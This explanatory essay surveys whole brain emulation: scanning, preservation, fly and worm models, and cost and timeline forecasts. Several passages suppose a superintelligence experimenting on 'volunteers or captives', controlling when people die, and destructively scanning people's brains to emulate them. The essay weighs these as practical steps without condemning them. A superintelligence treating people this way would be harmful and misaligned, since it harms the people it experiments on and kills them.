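Neuromodulators are chemicals that can alter the behaviour of many neurons at once, and their effects may last much longer than a spike. They include neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules, hundreds of which may interact in a brain. One neuropeptide, oxytocin, influences bonding between mothers and newborn babies. A wiring diagram does not show which cells neuropeptides would have reached, or in what amounts, because they can spread beyond the synapse and persist.

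The brain also depends on the body for hormones, sensations and feedback from movement. To predict how a woman would respond to a new drug, a superintelligence would need to know what her gut and liver did to the drug before it reached her brain. A brain scan would not contain that information, but the superintelligence could scan her body as well, or measure her metabolism while she was alive.

Better inference, like better instruments, could recover some of what scans now miss. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a neural network on structural images and protein labels of about 13,650 excitatory synapses. The network learned to locate synapses from structure alone, scoring 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed synapses and false detections. A superintelligence might extend this to many other molecules, but only those that leave a visible trace in the structure. Tavakoli and colleagues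 limited their predictions to excitatory synapses because inhibitory ones have less distinct shapes.

### From structure to function

Turning a map into a working model requires calculating what each neuron does with its inputs. In one of the simplest models, the total input to neuron *i* is the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ over every neuron *j*, where *r*ⱼ is how often neuron *j* fires and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to *i*. The strength is positive if *j* excites *i* and negative if *j* inhibits *i*.

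A connectome shows which pairs of neurons share a synapse. Most pairs don't, so most of the weights, which represent the strengths of connections between neurons, are zero. For pairs that do, the number of synapses gives a rough guide to the size of the weight. Its sign depends on transmitters and receptors, and its exact size depends on molecules that electron microscopy barely detects. The modeller also has to know how each neuron turns its total input into spikes, which depends on its ion channels. A model of the fly's brain has reproduced parts of its feeding and grooming circuits with rough guesses at these properties, but those behaviours are instinctive, and rough guesses might not be good enough to reproduce what one individual has learned.

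Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge. Recording a living brain helps, but it may not be enough to determine function either. Two neurons could fire together because one excites the other, or because a third neuron excites both. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by switching one neuron on or off and seeing what changes.

Testing every pair of neurons would be infeasible even in a fly, whose 140,000 neurons make almost 20 billion ordered pairs. Pospisil and colleagues proposed using the connectome to narrow the search. Only about 0.01% of pairs form synapses, so if neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, roughly two million connections would still have to be measured in living flies.

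Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying what they learn to mammals. A superintelligence could do something similar with people by recording and perturbing neurons in a limited number of volunteers or captives, scanning the same brains afterwards, and using the results to interpret scans of everyone else. It would then need living humans to work out the method, but perhaps not to apply it. Whether this would work depends on how differently two neurons that look alike on a scan can behave, which nobody has measured for a whole human brain.

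### Why not scan a living brain?

Scanning a brain while it was still working would avoid these losses, but no existing instrument can do this at the necessary resolution. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain without surgery, but it detects changes in blood oxygen rather than spikes. At a resolution of one cubic millimetre, each point combines signals from tens of thousands of neurons. The blood response takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so a single image taken while someone listens to a story can reflect more than 20 words. Electrodes on the scalp are much faster, but each picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons, mostly near the brain's surface.

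Finer methods require access to the brain itself. Electrodes can record individual spikes, but only from cells close to them, and filling a human brain with electrodes would damage it. Researchers can also give neurons genes that make them glow when active, then watch them through a microscope. In mice, this has worked for up to a million neurons at once, but at only about one image a second. Tissue scatters light, which limits how deep this method can reach. Even in small animals, the best simultaneous recordings have covered only about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in *C. elegans*.

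Mapping the wiring of living tissue is also difficult. Tavakoli and colleagues mention LIONESS, a light-microscopy method that has reconstructed living brain tissue in three dimensions, but not accurately enough to map circuits synapse by synapse. A living brain moves and changes, and too much light or radiation damages it, whereas researchers can image a fixed brain for years.

Some of these limits are firmer than others. A superintelligence might invent better probes, and it would not have to respect the medical and ethical rules that restrict recordings from people. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect the physical constraints on recording every neuron in a whole mammalian brain to remain severe for the foreseeable future. They consider mapping the brain's structure difficult, but not fundamentally limited in the same way. A superintelligence with instruments like ours would most practically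 record what it could from a living person and then scan her brain destructively.

### Could a preserved brain still contain memories?

Neuroscientists disagree about how much a destructive brain scan would capture. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

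Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that lasting changes in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details, are the main structural basis of long-term memory. They were more divided about whether anyone could read a memory from that structure. The survey asked them to imagine a static snapshot of an entire brain, including its biomolecules, and science advanced enough to interpret it. Under those conditions, 45.6% agreed that at least one specific, non-trivial memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, could in theory be recovered, while 32.1% disagreed.

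Survey respondents were also asked for probabilities, assuming that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had been used successfully. This procedure chemically fixes an animal's brain and then stores it at a very low temperature.

| What respondents estimated | Median probability |
|---|---|
| The preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| Its structure, combined with recordings from other members of the species, would be enough to build an emulation with the original's long-term memories | 40% |
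| Its structure, combined with recordings made earlier from the same animal's brain cells, would be enough to build that emulation | 62% |

The median answer to the first question was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The first two medians are also oddly similar. Decoding a few memories should be much easier than reproducing an animal's whole long-term memory, although the second question supplied additional recordings. Many respondents may have thought that the structure contained either nearly everything useful or nearly nothing useful. Others may have been guessing, and some wrote in their comments that their answers were wild speculation.

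In the survey, access to the living animal before the scan raised the median probability by 22 percentage points. Neuroscientists who think such access helps would expect a careful superintelligence to study people alive before it destroyed their brains. The survey had no question about how much recording would be enough, so this result gives no reason to think the superintelligence would have to keep studying them indefinitely.

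The result is weak evidence about what preserved brains contain. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the COSYNE group responded, and about a quarter of those who began did not finish. The specialists' median estimate for decoding memories was 30%, against 50% for the others, though with so few specialists the difference could have been due to chance. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for brain preservation were less likely to select themselves. But respondents had to assume ideal preservation and give opinions about experiments that nobody had performed.

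Respondents also disagreed about how much detail a scan would need. A majority thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. If they are right, current electron microscopy would not be enough, and expansion microscopy would help only if researchers knew which molecules to label. When asked what might be necessary besides the snapshot, 46.5% chose measurements of changing neural activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. A superintelligence might therefore need records of a person's life to interpret a scan of her brain.

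### How well can a whole brain be preserved?

A scan can capture only what the preserved tissue retains. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation has kept the wiring and support cells of whole animal brains intact, according to research cited by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, and scientists expect it to keep most proteins, fats and nucleic acids in place too. The method could let a superintelligence preserve a brain now and scan it later with better instruments. But fixation is irreversible with present technology, so nobody can revive the animal to test whether it can still run a maze it had learned.

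Delay after death makes the record worse. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on biostasis, the long-term preservation of humans in the hope of reviving them. They asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that tracing at least 95% of synapses to their cells had become impossible, assuming that cooling began within minutes of the heart stopping. Most answers ranged from 3 to 6 hours at the low end to 2 to 5 days at the high end. A superintelligence that controlled when people died could avoid the delay by starting the procedure while they were alive, as laboratories do with animals.

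Seventeen of the respondents said that if connections could be traced throughout a brain, they would be more than 95% confident that most long-term memories and the information critical to personal identity had survived. Four said no indirect measurement could convince them. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in the field are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists. One respondent asked for experiments showing that preserved connections correlate with preserved memories in mammals.

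Reversible preservation would allow a more direct test, in which researchers teach an animal something, preserve it, revive it and see whether it remembers. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes such an experiment in *C. elegans*, in which worms that had learned a behaviour before cryopreservation still showed it after revival. One of the paper's authors carried out the experiment, and nobody has independently replicated it. The worms were tested alive, so the result shows that a memory can survive cryopreservation, but not that anyone could read it from a scan. When McKenzie and colleagues circulated their questionnaire in spring 2025, no one had reversibly preserved a whole mammal, and most respondents thought doing so was decades away.

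## How detailed must an emulation be to match the original?

Even with a perfect scan, the builder of an emulation would have to choose which details to model, because a brain contains more molecules than any computer could simulate. The model must leave most of them out, and if it omits something that matters, it will not behave like the original person. Models of worms and flies show what a simple model gets right and where it fails.

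### Levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain. The coarsest level represents mental functions or whole brain regions, but not individual neurons. The finest represents individual molecules and their quantum interactions. Three levels in between matter most for emulation.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations a second for one human brain |
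|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Which neurons connect, how strongly, and when each one fires | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the voltages, ion channels and ion concentrations in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic products in each part | 10^25 |

In a spiking network, a neuron is usually a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The electrophysiology level divides each neuron into compartments, because the voltage at the tip of a dendrite can differ from the voltage in the cell body. The metabolome level adds small molecules, so it could represent a neuron running short of fuel.

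Emulating a brain at the level of spikes would take roughly 10^18 operations a second, if each of 10^14 synapses needs ten operations every thousandth of a second (10^14 × 10 × 10^3). Moving from spikes to metabolites multiplies the work by ten million, which could make the hardware unaffordable.

The roadmap assumes that below some level of detail, finer details affect behaviour only through their averages, which the modeller can enter as fixed numbers. Engineers assume the same when they calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Some critics deny that brains have such a level. Those who accept that it exists have not yet found it and have mostly guessed where it lies. In a later model of when emulation might arrive, written for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg drew the required level at random from a range centred near detailed electrophysiology. He took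 that centre from the consensus of the workshop that led to the roadmap.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene criticized the roadmap for dealing almost entirely with collecting structural data. In *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said it did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out the rules of an unknown system from its inputs and outputs. He considered that problem fundamental to choosing the level of detail. A modeller can tell that a detail is unnecessary only by leaving it out and comparing the result with a working brain.

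### The 2025 scales and the "minimal brain emulation"

Zanichelli and colleagues replaced the single ladder with eleven scales, since a model can be detailed in one respect and crude in another. Seven describe how the model represents the brain: the accuracy of its wiring, the share of neurons it includes, the variety of its cell types, how far its connections can change, the detail within each neuron, its treatment of neuromodulators, and its time resolution. The other four describe the model's output, including how much of a personality it shows, whether it copes with situations unlike those used to build it, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years.

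A table by Zanichelli and colleagues includes a row for "minimal brain emulation". A model in that row has a complete connectome with verified synapses, covers roughly the whole body's nervous system, and has diverse cell types, perhaps including non-neuronal cells. Its synapses can form and disappear, its neurons have compartments, its several neuromodulator systems interact, and it runs in microsecond time steps. This standard is more demanding than the 2008 electrophysiology level because it requires a brain that rewires itself, and no existing model meets it. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all ten, and some of the properties appeared in no model.

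They also set a threshold for the phrase "whole brain", which other researchers use loosely. A model qualifies if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it represents.

A model can meet these standards and still be inaccurate, and a much simpler one might predict its original better. An agent that wanted only information about humans would care how accurate the predictions were. A missing component would matter to it if the omission made the predictions fail, which might not become apparent for a long time.

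### Forward dynamics and update rules

Some failures of an emulation take longer to appear because brains change on very different timescales. Forward dynamics, or how neurons respond to inputs given their present state, occur over milliseconds to seconds. Update rules govern how experience changes the neurons and synapses. Synapses can strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and the brain forms and removes them over days to weeks.

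The state *x* in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation can be split into a fast part *v*, for voltages and firing, and a slow part *w*, for synaptic strengths and other lasting properties. Then

*v*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*(*t*), *v*(*t*), *w*(*t*))

*w*(*t*+1) = *w*(*t*) + *h*(*v*(*t*), *w*(*t*), *c*(*t*))

where *I* is the input and *c* stands for chemical conditions such as hormone levels, sleep and drugs. The function *f* contains the forward dynamics and *h* the update rules. Most current brain models set *h* to zero, which freezes the synapses.

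A frozen emulation could seem normal for a while. Suppose someone asks an emulated woman what she thought of a film she saw years before the scan. Her memory of the film is in *w*, which the scan recorded, and continuing activity in *v* can preserve what has just been said for a short time. The real *w* would change very little over a few minutes, so holding it fixed introduces only a small error. But once the activity dies down, nothing remains of the conversation. If the questioner returns the next day, she won't recognise him, and she will never learn his name however often he repeats it.

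Researchers understand forward dynamics much better than update rules, which describe how synapses change with learning. The equations for electrical signals in neurons have held up in experiments for decades, although nobody knows how much of the detail an emulation needs. Update rules are harder to measure because the methods that can image individual synapses throughout a piece of brain destroy the tissue, so scientists can't observe how those synapses change afterward. Scientists have fitted learning rules to neurons stimulated in the laboratory, but those rules may not hold for a brain's activity in ordinary life.

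The effects of drugs, sleep loss and gene variants suggest what a small mistake in *h* might do. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories. Some antidepressants change how people process emotion. Lack of sleep interferes with consolidating memories, and a gene variant that changes one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects thinking. None of these makes a person incoherent. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might likewise remain recognisable but learn, worry or recover from disappointment differently from the original. The comparison is imperfect because the same drugs also affect forward dynamics, and because a wrong rule could push the model into a state that no living brain can reach.

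Small errors matter more when they are all in the same direction. Suppose the average strength of a group of synapses should stay constant, but an emulation strengthens them by 0.01% a day. After a month they would be 0.3% too strong, a difference too small to notice. After thirty years they would be about three times as strong as they should be (1.0001^10,950 ≈ 3). If the daily errors were the same size but random in direction, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 1%. Living neurons have mechanisms that pull their activity back towards a normal range, and including these mechanisms in an emulation might limit the drift.

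A superintelligence might not need living people to learn the rules. It could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them in many ways and destroy batches at different times to see how their molecules had changed, or it could simulate a synapse molecule by molecule. People share most of these rules, though experience wires each brain differently, so once the superintelligence had worked out the rules and how common genetic variants alter them, it could apply them to many scans. It would still have to check the rules against whole brains in living bodies, because neurons in a dish do not go through sleep, grief or puberty.

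### The worm: a complete map and the wrong signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate, since it has only 302 neurons and a complete wiring diagram. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how much can be learned from that diagram about how signals travel between neurons. They used light to activate individual neurons in the heads of living worms and recorded the other neurons' responses through changes in calcium. They measured 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible ordered pairs among the 188 neurons in the atlas. They noted whether the signal excited or inhibited the second neuron, how strong it was and how long it took.

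The signals differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms traced part of the difference to chemical signals that spread outside synapses. Biologists had already mapped this nervous system completely, so a better map of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

Modellers can now use the atlas to test their models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* repeats the experiment in software, stimulating model neurons one at a time and mapping how the others respond. This map can then be compared with the measured one.

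Lifelike movement is easier to reproduce than correct signals. BAAIWorm, a simulation of a worm in its surroundings, connects detailed model neurons to a simulated body and reproduces basic locomotion. But as *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out, its brain is a circuit of 136 neurons for sensing and moving. That is 45% of the worm's neurons, half of what Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain". Its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, and it does not represent any particular worm. The simulations in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) also leave out signalling outside synapses. That study compared groups of neurons in its model with groups in the atlas and found that they differed.

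### A fly brain model tested on living flies

The best-tested whole-brain model uses far more neurons, but far simpler ones. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons from a map of one female fruit fly's brain. The finished map has 139,255 neurons, so the model just passes the 90% threshold.

Every neuron in Shiu and colleagues' model follows the same equations. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises or falls with each incoming spike, and leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The effect of one neuron on another is proportional to the number of synapses between them, and whether it raises or lowers the voltage depends on the neurotransmitter that software inferred from the microscope images. The researchers took the other constants from earlier work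 and left one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts.

Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fire in every run. After the connection strengths were shuffled, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the measured wiring.

The researchers then tested the model's predictions in living flies. For each of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, they bred flies in which red light would activate that type, and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the 95 types for which it predicted no movement, four produced it. The model was therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no movement" would have been correct for 87%, because only 14 types produced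 movement.

Other tests were harder to pass by luck. Biologists had thought a class of taste neurons called Ir94e made flies more attracted to food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues activated them in living flies and found the same pattern. The model also predicted that one group of touch neurons in the antennae would not activate a grooming neuron it connects to directly, and calcium recordings matched this prediction. Of the 164 predictions the researchers could check, 91% were consistent with the experiments, or 84% without the large proboscis screen.

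The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which triggers feeding in real flies, perhaps by silencing a neuron that normally suppresses feeding. The model probably missed it because all its neurons are silent until something activates them, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to inhibit. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that seems to act through neuropeptides.

Shiu and colleagues built the model from one fly and tested it on others. The tests succeeded because feeding and grooming circuits are much the same from fly to fly.

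### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account posted days later, describes the work much more cautiously.

Shiu worked on the project, and the brain is his model, so the map supplies the route from a taste or a touch on the antennae to the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physical model with 87 joints. Eon's engineers chose a few command neurons, assigned each a job such as steering, walking forward or grooming, and set by hand how strongly each should affect the body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then turned the commands into leg movements.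 The engineers also connected a model of the fly's visual system, but called its contribution somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influenced behaviour.

Eon compares this arrangement to predicting a car's motion from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means that the graceful walking in the video came from the trained controllers. The model's synapses are fixed, and hunger and hormones are largely missing. Eon says the result does not prove that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behavior. As of mid-October 2026, the company had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the system, according to the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant.

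Two weeks after the announcement, another group showed that lifelike movement is weak evidence that an emulation matches the original. As described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues made a network based on a worm's connectome control a simulated fly. They placed a small trained network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs, and the fly walked with a convincing six-legged gait, even though worms have no legs. With enough training of the connecting network, almost any sufficiently rich network might have worked as well as the worm's.

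Carboncopies, an organisation devoted to brain emulation, responded to the Eon episode by calling for agreed success criteria for each emulation goal. One useful test would be to switch off a neuron that was not used to build the model, in both the model and a living animal, and compare the effects.

### Whole nervous systems, female and male

Newer maps cover the nerve cord as well as the brain, so researchers can follow signals to the neurons that move the legs. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated such a map from a female fly, using Shiu's equations and no training. They tested 15 pathways with known functions, and seven met every criterion. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input synapses. One failure was the last step of the escape response. An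 electrical junction helps carry that signal in a living fly, but the map records only chemical synapses. When the researchers added a connection by hand to stand in for the junction, the signal got through.

They then put the network in a simulated body and released it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources. The virtual flies reached 95% of the sources on average. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the flies reached 18%.

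The network did not compute the fly's turns, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the wiring can navigate. A hand-written rule steered the fly by comparing the odour on its two sides, and the network supplied only a single number for how attractive the odour was. Minnick and colleagues say this themselves. They also show that a fly without the brain region that produces this number approaches the odour again when the number is set by hand.

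In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt and extended the experiment. His version reached 22.8 of the 32 sources. With the steering rule switched off, it reached 1.9, no better than a random walk. With the attractiveness fixed, the intact network reached 23.5 sources and a shuffled network reached 22.9. Both papers are preprints, but their conclusions about the mechanism are the same.

Muñoz Arias also simulated the complete map of a male fly's nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses, alongside the female map. In simulated bodies, both networks extended the proboscis in response to sugar and resisted when something pushed a leg joint. The resistance persisted in 39 of 40 tests in which he replaced the muscles with different motors, springs and artificial muscles. The male network also signalled an escape when a dark disc loomed on one side, but the female network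 never did.

Neither network could make its simulated body stand. The bodies stayed at the height of a limp fly, and with all six legs on the ground they tipped over instead of walking. Simulating sugar on the feet had no effect on MN9 in either map, although sugar there makes real flies extend the proboscis. Muñoz Arias suggests three reasons for the lack of coordination: synapse counts are a poor substitute for synaptic strengths, the model omits neuromodulation and most electrical junctions, and the simulated body may differ from a real one.

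More detail did not always help. When he modelled the leg circuits with individual spikes, they produced a rhythm in at most 5% of 4,320 runs. When he modelled only each neuron's average firing rate, a coarser description, most of the leg circuits in the male map and half of those in the female map oscillated. The levels of the 2008 roadmap are therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy by themselves. A detailed model needs more numbers, and if the modeller has to guess them, it may do worse than a rougher model.

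The two maps don't show how much individuals differ, because they cover only one animal of each sex. Some connections between the balance organs and the flight muscles were 4 to 20 times stronger in the male, but Muñoz Arias could not tell whether this was due to sex, individual variation or mapping errors. Results can also differ between simulations of the same animal. Minnick and colleagues found that strong sugar input made MN9 fire about twice a second in a simulation based on the female map. Muñoz Arias used the same equations with a different count of that animal's synapses and found a much stronger response.

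The modellers did not know what values to put into their models, but computing power was not the obstacle in any of this work. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single programmable chip. Most of the modelling failures point to missing synaptic strengths, electrical junctions, background activity and neuromodulators, and none yet shows that an emulation must follow individual molecules.

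### A fly that learned the wrong lesson

Minnick and colleagues also gave their virtual fly an update rule. Real flies learn to avoid an odour when dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, a region involved in learning. The rule weakened those synapses whenever the virtual fly received a punishment signal while the odour was present. Before training, all 20 virtual flies reached the source of the odour. After training, they turned away from it and none reached it.

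But the simulated flies also turned away when the punishment came without any odour. About two-thirds of the neurons that should have represented the odour were active all the time, so the rule weakened their synapses whatever the fly was smelling. In real flies, only 5 to 10% of these neurons respond to a given odour. The simulated neurons were too active because one class of synapse earlier in the pathway was much too strong in the model. When the researchers reduced these synapses to 15% of their original strength, the simulated flies avoided the odour only if it had accompanied the punishment.

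The uncorrected network was the one that had reached 95% of the odour sources. Its error did no visible harm while the synapses stayed fixed, but it disrupted learning once they could change. Similarly, an emulated person could pass every test in her first hour and then learn the wrong things from later experiences.

### Matching fidelity to purpose

How much of this detail matters depends on what the superintelligence wants to learn. If it wants population statistics, errors peculiar to one emulation may cancel out. Suppose it averages the answers of *n* emulated people, and each answer contains an independent error with standard deviation σ and an error *b* that all the emulations share. The expected squared error of the average is *b*² + σ²/*n*. With a million emulations the second term almost disappears, but the first remains. For example, adding emulations won't correct for a faulty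 update rule that makes all of them slightly too anxious. The superintelligence could estimate *b* by comparing a sample of emulations with a sample of living people, and then correct for it. To forecast many such statistics, it could use a statistical model of behaviour instead of simulating neurons.

Emulating a particular person for a short conversation requires much more individual detail but less ability to change. Fixed synapses might be enough, provided the scan captured the person's memories. The fly models offer little evidence on whether a scan can do this, because none of the teams tested whether a network built from one fly's brain retained what that fly had learned. A direct test would be to train a fly to avoid one of two odours, scan its brain, and see which odour the model avoided.

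How long the conversation can last is also uncertain. An emulated juror whose synapses cannot change might reach a sensible verdict after hearing ten minutes of evidence, but in a three-week trial she would forget the first witness before the second appeared. One success criterion in the 2008 roadmap, "social role-fit emulation", requires an emulation to fill a particular human role, such as a job. Almost any job requires remembering the previous day, so the emulation would need working update rules.

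Following one person's development over decades is the most demanding purpose. The emulation would need accurate update rules adjusted for her genes, a body that aged, and a world that responded to her. The superintelligence could not check the result against her own later life, because the scan would have killed her. It could test the rules on short-lived animals, or see whether its emulations aged much as living people do, but these tests would show only that the emulated life was believable. That might satisfy an agent that wanted to know how human lives tend to go, but not one that wanted to know what this woman would have become, because slightly wrong update rules could produce an equally believable life that she would never have led.

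## How soon and at what cost could a human brain be emulated?

Predictions of when someone will first emulate a human brain range from the 2040s to never. Nearly all assume that human scientists will do the work with roughly today's funding. A superintelligence would work faster, but it would still have to prepare tissue, build instruments and run a model too large for any ordinary computer. The predictions are useful because they show which steps take the most time and money.

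### Forecasts before 2020

*Brain emulation roadmap* (2008) came out of a two-day workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in May 2007 for experts on brain scanning, computing, neurobiology and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that if computers kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, computers would be powerful enough to run a human brain as a spiking network by 2019 and as a detailed electrophysiological model by 2033.

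The hardware for a spiking network arrived within a few years of that date, at a very high price. About 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips can supply the 10^18 operations a second that it needs. Max Schons, who led the 2025 State of Brain Emulation report, recounts in an essay for Asimov Press that researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips in 2024. Their model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took ten hours. They had no connectome, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The model therefore had as many neurons as a human brain but did not emulate any particular person's brain.

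The neuroscientist Henry Markram promised in a 2009 lecture that a human brain would be simulated on a computer within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. In 2019 there was still no working model of a human brain.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to allow for everything that might cause a delay. A Monte Carlo model repeatedly draws random values for its uncertain inputs and calculates the result each time, which gives a spread of possible results. Sandberg's inputs included the level of detail an emulation would need, the cost of computing, progress in scanning and neuroscience, and a project budget of between $1 million and $1 billion. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives the median date as 2064. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Computing cost floor soon*,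 quotes a median of 2059, with a 25% chance by 2047 and a 75% chance by 2074. The two medians, which both assume that emulation is possible, probably come from different versions of the paper.

Hanson's main objection was that Sandberg's model had computing costs permanently stop falling by about 2040. This matters most in the runs where emulation arrives late, because the delay in those runs tends to come from a lack of affordable hardware. The model's budget is also low by today's standards, since even $1 billion would not pay for a human brain scan at any price now offered. The model's most useful result may be that the cause of delay varies from run to run. If scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, there will already be enough hardware to run a great many copies of the first emulation.

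Some critics expect that a human brain will never be emulated. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to model individual molecules, which he considers infeasible.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

Newer estimates start from the cost of mapping a brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce about 500 petabytes of images, at a cost of $200–300 million. People would then proofread the traced neurons, which would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 a neuron. The whole project could take 17 years.

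Proofreading thus made up at least 95% of the cost, and software has since improved it more than any other part. Schons writes that Google's PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome Trust's $7–21 billion would fall to roughly $90–260 million. Schons now sees a path to a complete mouse map in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a mouse map to take longer, another 10 to 15 years, after six years for the fly. The US National Institutes of Health has a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

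Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a connectome has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the worm *C. elegans* in the 1980s to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Mammalian neurons are harder to reconstruct because they are larger and branch more. Proofreading one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more and cost about $1,000, according to Schons. At that price, proofreading a human brain would cost $86 trillion. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

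Schons expects the price to fall because he assumes that software will soon do almost all the proofreading, leaving mainly the cost of microscopes, tissue processing, storage and computing. He multiplies his mouse estimate by a thousand to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one.

### Schons's forecast for a human brain

A connectome is only part of an emulation. Schons wants researchers to begin with an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, and thinks a well-validated emulation of one could exist in three to eight years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short version of the 2025 report, puts the cost of such a project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's.

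If the small-animal emulation succeeds, Schons's optimistic guess is about $1 billion for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. He thinks the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human, which could push human emulation close to 2100. These are informed guesses based on technological trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers, rather than results from a model like Sandberg's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, also puts human emulation a few decades away, but it reports the same team's findings, so it is not independent support.

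Schons doubts that AI will shorten these timelines much. Emulation requires a long series of steps, many of which involve handling biological tissue, and speeding up a few would not speed up the others. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could bring the dates forward.

These estimates are for a generic human brain. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many individuals, and Schons expects that the first emulations won't have any particular person's memories or personality. He treats the faithful transfer of one person as a further and more speculative step. An agent that wanted to learn how human brains work in general might therefore be able to do so long before it could question an emulation of a particular person.

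People who work on preserving brains were willing to give odds on that further step, but not dates. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 of them how likely it was that emulation would ever be technically able to revive people preserved in 2025 or earlier. The average answer was 62%, and 14 respondents expected emulation to become available before any other method of revival. Technicians preserved many of those people hours after death, with imperfect methods, so the respondents might give higher odds for a brain that a superintelligence preserved carefully. Nearly a quarter of the respondents leaned towards thinking that an emulation would not be a revival at all, which may have lowered their estimates for reasons unrelated to the technology.

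### If superintelligence comes first

Most forecasters expect human-level AI before human emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews predictions of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends give central dates in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047. Schons expects a human emulation at about the same time, but he calls his date optimistic, and the survey median has been moving earlier.

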